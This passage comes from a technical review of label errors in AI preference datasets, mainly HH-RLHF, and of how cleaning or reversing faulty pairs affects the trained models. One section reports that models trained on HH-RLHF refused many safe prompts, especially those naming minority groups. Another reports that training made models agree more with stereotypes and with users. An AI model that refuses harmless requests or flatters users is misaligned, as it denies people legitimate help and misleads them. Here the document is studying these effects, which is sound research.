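The rewards also show likelihood displacement in an ordinary run with a recent model. Both responses became less likely, even in the clean sample. This run used $\beta = 0.05$, so an average reward of −0.86 for chosen responses means that their log-probability fell by about 17 on average. In a 60-token response, that makes each token (a word or part of a word) about 25% less likely on average. This may well be harmless, since a 2026 model can write better answers than a 2022 model did, but Song and colleagues did not examine what the policy wrote instead.

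They also measured whether training worked against particular pairs. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on pair $i$ at step 100, and $\Delta\theta$ the change in the parameters between steps 100 and 600. If $g_i \cdot \Delta\theta > 0$, the change tends to increase the loss on that pair. This was true of 56.7% of the faulty pairs, 37.0% of the clean ones, and 44.9% of the pairs that looked as suspicious as the faulty ones but that Gemini had cleared. The conflict was therefore present before the losses separated. But training also worked against more than a third of the clean pairs, so a conflict is weak evidence that any one label is wrong.

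A bad label can still do harm when the policy doesn't fit it. At the average margins in the table, the weight $\sigma(-m)$ is about 0.56 for a faulty pair and 0.33 for a clean one, so each faulty pair counts about 1.7 times as much in the parameter updates. If 15% of HH-RLHF's labels are reversed and the remaining pairs behave like the clean sample, the reversed pairs would supply about 23% of the total weight.

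Whether these pulls cancel out depends on their direction. By step 600, the gradients of the faulty pairs were 76 times more aligned with one another than those of the clean pairs. The alignment between any two was still slight, at about 0.012 on a scale where identical gradients score 1, but over 3,869 pairs it makes the combined pull about seven times as strong as it would be if the directions were unrelated. The alignment could mean that workers repeatedly made the same kinds of mistake, or it could arise because every pair that contradicts what the policy has learned pushes it to unlearn the same thing.

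A policy can still learn well from data with many doubtful labels. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best pairs, its labels differed from the rule "the larger model wins" on 19.5% of them. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the simple rule. Many of the pairs on which the labels differed were probably close, and nothing suggests that the differences shared a bias, as workers' mistakes might.

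### What both-bad pairs taught three older models

Chehbouni and colleagues trained models on HH-RLHF to see what the harmless part, with its many pairs of bad responses, teaches them. They chose GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B because these old models had little safety training, so any caution would come from the dataset. They fine-tuned each model on the chosen responses and then trained it with DPO. They used three versions of the data, which were the helpful part alone, the full dataset, and a version without any pair whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

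They tested the models on XSTest, which combines unsafe requests with safe ones that merely sound dangerous. The table shows how often each model refused:

| Model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful part | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| | Without identity terms | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful part | 0.1% | 1.4% |
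| | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| | Without identity terms | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful part | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| | Without identity terms | 21.4% | 59.3% |

The harmless part clearly taught these models to refuse, even though few of its chosen responses are acceptable by the same team's standards. This fits the idea that a policy can learn from the difference between two bad responses. The models also partly learned to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones, but they refused between a sixth and a third of the safe ones.

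Some of these refusals probably only expressed confusion. Chehbouni and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the responses from GPT-2 large after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful part. Some of these responses said that the model didn't understand the question. Many of the chosen responses in the harmless part are useless in the same way, and the loss raises their probability just as it would for a well-explained refusal.

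Refusal rates also varied with the group a prompt mentioned. Chehbouni and colleagues took 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination and put each of the 50 identity terms into every one. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 large refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people. The rates were 30% for "young" and 20% for "older".

These differences broadly match the dataset, where "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part and "old" and "young" in the helpful part. In a red-teaming conversation about a minority, the rejected response is often the one that engages with the subject. A model trained on enough such examples can learn to avoid the group's name, even when the question is innocent. Leaving out prompts with identity terms lowered the refusal rate for nearly all of those terms, which supports this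 explanation. But it did not remove the problem, and it also lowered refusals of unsafe prompts in all three models.

### Bias, truthfulness and toxicity

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested a wider range of behaviour. They trained three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B on about 100,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen responses. They then trained one copy with DPO and another with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, using a separate reward model for PPO.

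| Behaviour | Average change | Stage responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with stereotypes | Up 150% | Mostly imitation |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Down 25% | Mostly imitation |
| Leaking private information | Up 12% | – |
| Recognising immoral acts | Error rate down 31% | Both stages |
| Toxic language | Hardly any | Up slightly after imitation, then down |

The changes are relative to each model before training. Two of the worst results, the rise in stereotypes and the loss of accuracy, come mostly from imitation, which uses only the chosen responses, so the rejected side was not their main cause. DPO also does not always reduce truthfulness, since Pan, Cai and colleagues' model improved on TruthfulQA after training on UltraFeedback.

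The rejected responses did help reduce toxicity. An automatic detector rated 5.7% of the chosen responses and 8.6% of the rejected ones highly toxic. Copying the chosen responses made the models slightly more toxic, and comparing those responses with the rejected ones lowered toxicity by roughly the same amount.

The results on stereotypes and ethics may have a common cause. The stereotype test shows the model a stereotype and marks it as biased if it says yes. The ethics test describes an act that is always immoral and asks whether it is against human morality, so the correct answer is always yes. A model that had become more likely to say yes would do worse on the stereotype test and better on the ethics test. Li and colleagues suspect that the helpful part of HH-RLHF taught the models to agree with users, which would explain the stereotype results. It could also explain much of the apparent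 improvement in ethics.

The six models in these two studies date from 2019 to 2023, and the largest has about 7 billion parameters. Using old models makes it easier to trace a behaviour to the dataset, but a current model starts with far more knowledge and usually some safety training. Li and colleagues expect larger models to show similar trends, mainly because earlier work found that size alone doesn't make a model more trustworthy. Song and colleagues used a much newer model but tracked probabilities and rankings, not refusals, bias or truthfulness.

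## What happens when faulty pairs are removed or reversed

If faulty pairs do harm, a model trained without them should be better than one trained on the original data. At least five studies have made this comparison. Yeh and colleagues, Djuhera and colleagues, and Song and colleagues each retrained models after auditing the labels. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) sorted HH-RLHF's pairs by how a reward model's loss on them behaved during training. All five studies report gains, ranging from barely measurable to very large.

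| Study | Change to the data | Model trained | Evaluator | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | HH-RLHF: reversed 7% of pairs, dropped about 8% | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o, on 100 prompts | Won or tied 77% against the uncleaned model |
| Zhang, Jing and colleagues | HH-RLHF: kept only pairs with steadily low loss | Policies trained with a reward model | GPT-4 | Win rate up 9 points on helpful prompts and 24 on harmless ones |
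| Yeh and Li, best method | Four datasets: dropped pairs that most of six reward models disputed | Llama 3 8B | A separate reward model | Average score up 0.14 to 2.16 |
| Djuhera and colleagues, full recipe | Kept about 190,000 pairs from five datasets | Eight models | 14 standard tests | 1.1 to 2.5 points over TuluDPO |
| Djuhera and colleagues, label order only | Dropped pairs whose chosen response did not score higher | Two models | The same 14 tests | 0.5 to 1.5 points |
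| Song and colleagues | HH-RLHF: reversed 2,890 pairs, dropped 974 | Qwen3.5-9B | Original test labels | 0.1 and 0.5 points in two runs |

### What a 77% win-or-tie rate means

Yeh and colleagues reversed the label of each pair in which all eight of their reward models scored the rejected response higher. They dropped pairs in the harmless part if only one to three models scored the chosen response higher, because both responses in these pairs were often bad. They kept the rest, then trained one model on the original data and one on the cleaned data.

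The 77% figure is less impressive than it sounds because it counts ties as well as wins. Two equally good models that tie on a share $t$ of prompts would each score $(1+t)/2$, which is 65% when 30% are ties. The cleaned model lost on 23% of prompts, so it won more often than it lost if fewer than 54% were ties. With only 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the 77% figure is about 68% to 84%.

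Yeh and Li's larger comparison shows how much the win-or-tie rate can overstate a method's benefit. They tested 13 methods on four datasets, for a total of 52 combinations. The model trained on cleaned data won or tied more than half of the time in 45 of them, but its average score from a separate reward model rose in only 22. After one attempt at cleaning PKU-SafeRLHF, the model won or tied 55% of the time even though its average score halved.

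Yeh and colleagues also report that cleaning raised the accuracy of preference predictions from 72% to 83%, but they measured the 83% on a different test set, which they had cleaned in the same way as the training data. That would make the test easier for any model whose rankings tend to agree with the cleaning. If the original model ranked 30% of the reversed pairs and 45% of the dropped pairs correctly under the original labels, it would score about 78% on the cleaned test set without any retraining. The easier test could therefore account for about half of the gain.

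### Removing pairs or reversing them

Five of the methods in *Clean First, Align Later* came in two versions, one that removed suspicious pairs and one that reversed them. Removal gave the higher reward score in 16 of 20 comparisons. These are the scores for the methods that used a committee of six reward models or GPT-4o:

| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
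| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove if most reward models object | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse if most object | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove if all six object | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Reverse if all six object | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Remove if GPT-4o objects | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Reverse if GPT-4o objects | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Reversal helps only if the label is backwards. If both responses are harmful, it trains the model to prefer the other harmful response. Yeh and Li also read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs whose labels most of the reward models contradicted and 50 whose labels they matched. Many pairs in the first group had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Some in that group had correct labels, which reversal would have made wrong.

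HH-RLHF is a partial exception. For pairs where all six models disagreed with the label, reversing the label worked better than removing the pair. This supports Yeh and colleagues' decision to reverse the labels in their own unanimous group.

Some of the results are hard to explain by the data alone. In PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs whose labels all six models disagreed with halved the score, but removing the larger group that most of them disagreed with, which includes those same pairs, raised it by a third. The main results have no error bars, so it's unclear how much they would change if someone repeated the training. Another method gave scores of 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06 on HH-RLHF as it removed 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs. These ups and downs suggest that differences of a few tenths mean little.

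The gains from majority removal on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF are more convincing because they recurred with all five base models that Yeh and Li tried. They ranged from 0.7 to 1.4 points on HH-RLHF and from 1.4 to 2.7 on PKU-SafeRLHF. On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, the changes were small and sometimes negative. This fits the audits, which found that pairs of harmful responses are much more common in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF.

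Yeh and Li's explanation for why the committee beat GPT-4o is less convincing. They argue that when both responses are harmful, GPT-4o is forced to choose one and so keeps about half of these pairs, while a divided committee is more likely to remove them. But if each of six models chose at random, at least four would object only 34% of the time, so the committee would keep more of these pairs than GPT-4o. A more likely reason is that GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 10, and pairs with tied scores stayed in the dataset.

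### How much of the gain comes from fixing labels?

A cleaned dataset is usually smaller, and a smaller dataset can be better for reasons unrelated to its labels. One of Yeh and Li's methods ignored the responses and kept about 6,000 pairs with the most complex prompts. This discarded 96% of HH-RLHF, but the reward score rose from 6.00 to 6.72 and the model won or tied 76% of the time, more than with any other method. Removing disputed pairs gave an even higher reward score, so the labels probably matter too. A better test would compare removing disputed pairs with removing the same number of pairs at random.

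Some of the gain could also come from the imitation stage. Yeh and Li first trained each model to imitate the chosen responses, using either cleaned or original data, and then ran DPO. Removing a pair with two harmful responses therefore also removed a harmful response from the imitation data. Their results don't separate this benefit from any improvement in the preference stage.

Djuhera and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of label order. They took each of their five datasets and dropped only the pairs in which the reward model FsfairX did not score the chosen response higher. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the data before and after this step. The average over 14 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and following instructions rose in all ten comparisons:

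| Dataset | Llama, original | Llama, filtered | Qwen, original | Qwen, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 54.94 | 59.56 | 60.48 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 52.85 | 58.39 | 59.04 |
| ORPO mixture | 52.09 | 52.96 | 58.52 | 59.09 |
| HelpSteer2 | 50.44 | 51.36 | 57.02 | 58.56 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 50.62 | 58.11 | 58.82 |

These gains are modest but consistent, and they come from tests with fixed answers or automatic checks. They don't prove that the dropped labels were wrong, because the filter also removed many close pairs.

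The full recipe, UltraMix, did better, averaging 56.04 for Llama and 62.05 for Qwen. It also selected good prompts, removed duplicates and balanced task types. When the researchers left out the label-order filter, the averages fell to 52.86 and 58.79, both below TuluDPO. When they pooled all five datasets and used only that filter, the averages were even lower, at 51.74 and 57.77.

The poor result for the pooled data seems to contradict the table above, where the same filter improved every dataset. Pooling adds many code pairs, so the mix of tasks may explain the difference. But more code should not have lowered Llama's score on HumanEval, a programming test, which was 59.1 with the pooled data and 67.2 with TuluDPO. The benefit of correct label order evidently depends on what else is in the mixture.

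### Why the gains differ

Song and colleagues found the smallest gains partly because they changed the least data. They trained Qwen3.5-9B from scratch on four versions of HH-RLHF and tested how often it ranked responses in the labelled order:

| Version | Training pairs | Original test labels | Corrected test set | 142 corrected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 160,490 | 68.45% | 69.18% | 69.01% |
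| Confirmed errors deleted | 156,660 | 68.76% | 69.57% | 71.83% |
| All suspicious pairs deleted, without Gemini's check | 152,146 | 68.79% | 69.71% | 72.54% |
| Confirmed errors reversed, or deleted if both records were faulty | 159,516 | 68.96% | 69.77% | 70.42% |

The headline gain of 0.5 to 0.6 points is the difference between the best version of the model and the uncleaned one on each full test set. A second run with reversed labels scored only 68.55% on the original test labels, 0.1 points above the uncleaned model. The gain of 3.5 points on corrected pairs amounts to five more correct rankings out of 142.

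To check whether chance explained these results, Song and colleagues took a model that had completed 1,000 of 1,254 training steps and finished its training ten times, five on repaired data and five on uncleaned data. On the corrected pairs, all five repaired-data models beat all five uncleaned-data models, by 3.6 points on average. The difference on the whole corrected test set was 0.15 points, small enough to be chance. These runs probably understate the benefit because the data differed for only the last fifth of training.

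If 15% of HH-RLHF's labels are reversed, that is about 24,000 pairs. Song and colleagues swapped back 2,890, so correcting the rest could help considerably more. Zhang, Jing and colleagues skipped the 20% of pairs with the highest loss in each batch, and accuracy on HH-RLHF's test set rose from 68.1% to 72.4%. They also changed the order of the training data, so skipping pairs may not explain all of this gain.

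The evaluations also measure different things. By the rough formula given earlier, a half-point gain on HH-RLHF's faulty test labels means that correct rankings rise by about one point among pairs with a real difference. A small change in style can produce a large win rate if a chat judge favours it on every prompt, but it might not affect a mathematics test at all.

### When similar models clean and grade

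If a reward model removes every pair that its scores contradict, a similar model will probably rate the result highly, even if those scores are wrong. But using GPT-4o both to clean the data and to judge the trained models, with the same instructions, was not enough to produce good results in *Clean First, Align Later*. Removing the pairs whose labels contradicted GPT-4o's judgments produced models that won or tied only 49% of the time on HH-RLHF and 47% on HelpSteer2, among the worst results for either dataset.

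There is some evidence that reward models favour cleaning methods that use other reward models. Majority removal, which uses a committee of them, ranked first of the 13 methods on all four datasets when a separate reward model did the scoring. GPT-4o ranked it first on HelpSteer2, joint second on PKU-SafeRLHF, third on HH-RLHF and joint fifth on UltraFeedback. Yeh and Li checked the scores with two more reward models. One of these, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, belongs to the same series as a member of the committee, but the other, OffsetBias, still scored majority removal higher than no cleaning on every dataset. The bias therefore probably exaggerates the benefit of majority removal but doesn't account for all of it.

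In Song and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro corrected both the training and test labels. The version of the data made without Gemini did at least as well on the corrected pairs, which eases the concern about using Gemini for both. However, a version of Qwen3.5-9B selected the suspicious pairs in both sets, and the same model was then trained and tested. The original test labels are the safest measure, since any errors left in them should work against a model trained on cleaned data. Gains on those labels ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 points.

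Circularity can also arise during training, when a reward model filters its own data. It tends to keep pairs that agree with its current mistakes, which reinforces them. Zhang, Jing and colleagues tested this after reversing 40% of the training labels at random. A reward model scored 64.4 on RewardBench without filtering, 67.6 when it filtered its own data, and 74.4 when a second reward model selected its pairs. Because the second model learned from the same dataset, this approach can catch one model's accidental mistakes but not a bias that both have learned.

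### What cleaning can delete by mistake

A minority preference can look exactly like a labelling error. Suppose that 70% of users prefer a short answer, 30% prefer a detailed one, and the reward models used for cleaning agree with the majority. On the original labels, the ideal margin in favour of the short answer is $\log\frac{0.7}{0.3} = 0.85$. Removing or reversing every pair in which someone chose the detailed answer makes the labels unanimous, so the ideal margin becomes infinite.

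Yeh and Li acknowledge that cleaning may remove minority viewpoints, but they didn't measure how often it does. A grader that shares the majority's taste would count this removal as an improvement. In the earlier vote by eight reward models, about a quarter of HH-RLHF's labels had the support of fewer than half of the models. If 15% of all labels are reversed and removing that quarter caught all of them, about 40% of the removed pairs would still not be reversed.

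Yeh and colleagues kept most disputed pairs to preserve a range of preferences, but they reversed every label in the unanimous group. They had attributed 18% of the unreliable labels they classified in that group to subjective questions or to different criteria and thresholds, so some of their corrections replaced one person's preference with another's.

There is also evidence for removing ambiguous pairs. Zhang, Jing and colleagues trained reward models on different parts of HH-RLHF, used them to train policies, and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with a set of reference answers:

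| Pairs used to train the reward model | Helpful: won / lost | Harmless: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steadily low loss | 40.7% / 21.6% | 64.3% / 17.7% |
| Full dataset | 32.0% / 25.0% | 40.3% / 20.7% |
| High loss and low accuracy | 20.3% / 30.0% | 34.0% / 20.0% |
| Fluctuating loss and near-chance accuracy | 25.3% / 47.4% | 23.3% / 18.0% |

The last group, which the researchers call ambiguous, produced the worst results. In some of its pairs, people also found the two responses hard to tell apart. But the table doesn't show how the policy performed before this training, so the pairs may have harmed it or only done little to improve it. GPT-4 also gave one verdict for everyone, so its judgments can't show whether a policy had become worse for users with unusual tastes.

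Rare prompts risk being deleted for a different reason. Song and colleagues looked for labels that conflicted with those on similar prompts, but an unusual prompt has no close neighbours, so a conflict may only mean that the topics differ. They therefore exempted any prompt that was among the 15 nearest neighbours of at most one other prompt. This kept 2,409 prompts, about 1.5% of the dataset, and only 39 of them had confirmed errors.

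Quality filters can also change the balance of tasks. In the first version of UltraMix, prompts seeking information fell from 48.6% of TuluDPO to 28.5% of the mixture, and reasoning prompts fell from 19.0% to 5.8%. The mixture barely beat TuluDPO with Llama and did worse at following instructions. Djuhera and colleagues then restored 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, followed by 3,000 information and reasoning pairs that the filter had rejected and whose prompts were only of average quality. Those 3,000 pairs raised Llama's average score from 55.4 to 56.0, a surprisingly large gain for 1.6% of the data.

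### Labels that record more

People who clean a dataset have to guess at judgements that the original annotators could have recorded. Yeh and colleagues recommend giving annotators a "both are bad" button so that developers can find and remove the pairs they mark. They also suggest asking annotators to recheck a label when every reward model scores the rejected answer higher, and assigning more annotators to pairs that the models rank differently. The recheck would work better if annotators didn't know which answer the models scored higher, because they might otherwise defer to the models.

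Developers have often added graded preferences to the Bradley–Terry loss by choosing numbers themselves. For example, the developers of Llama 2 tried requiring an extra margin of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, instead let the reward model learn where each grade begins. If $s$ is the difference between the two scores, the probability that an annotator calls the responses about equal is

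$$P(\text{equal}) = \sigma(\zeta_1 - s) - \sigma(\zeta_{-1} - s)$$

Here $\zeta_{-1}$ and $\zeta_1$ are the learned lower and upper thresholds for a tie, and further thresholds separate the stronger grades. With thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5, the probability of a tie is 24% when the scores are equal and 11% when they differ by 2. Training on a tie therefore pulls the two scores together instead of pushing one above the other.

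Afsharrad and colleagues report that their models predict the strength of a preference to within one grade about 85% of the time. This is useful, but the task is easier than it sounds, because a model that always predicted "about equal" would be within one grade for 55% of pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference. Like the Bradley–Terry loss, the method also can't distinguish a pair of excellent answers from a pair of terrible ones.

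Rating each response separately solves that problem. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset for aligning models with Islamic ethical and legal traditions. Experts rated responses from three models as "great", "acceptable" or "unacceptable". They kept a prompt only if at least one response was unacceptable, then wrote, edited or approved a better answer. The researchers later paired the unacceptable responses with these answers, so "rejected" in those pairs means that experts found the response unacceptable, not just worse than the other answer.

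Even with this careful design, preference training had no clear benefit. Sencar and colleagues had experts compare the finished models on 150 new prompts. The experts preferred the model that had learned to imitate the curated answers in 51.3% of judgements and the baseline in 14.4%. They preferred the model further trained on about 5,400 preference pairs in 28.0% of judgements and the model without that training in 20.9%, but this difference was not statistically significant. There may have been too few prompts to detect a small gain, or imitation may already have taught the model most of what the pairs contained.

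No single type of label supplies everything a later auditor would want:

| Label collected | Records ties? | Separates two good answers from two bad ones? |
|---|---|---|
| One forced choice | No | No |
| Choice with "tie" and "both are bad" buttons | Yes | Only when the annotator names no winner |
| Graded preference with an "equal" option | Yes | No |
| Rating for each response | Yes, as equal ratings | Yes |

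Any of these can also show whether annotators disagree, but only if several of them judge each pair and the dataset keeps their individual answers. HelpSteer2 comes close to a complete record because it has both ratings and graded comparisons. Collecting both is worthwhile because they often conflict.
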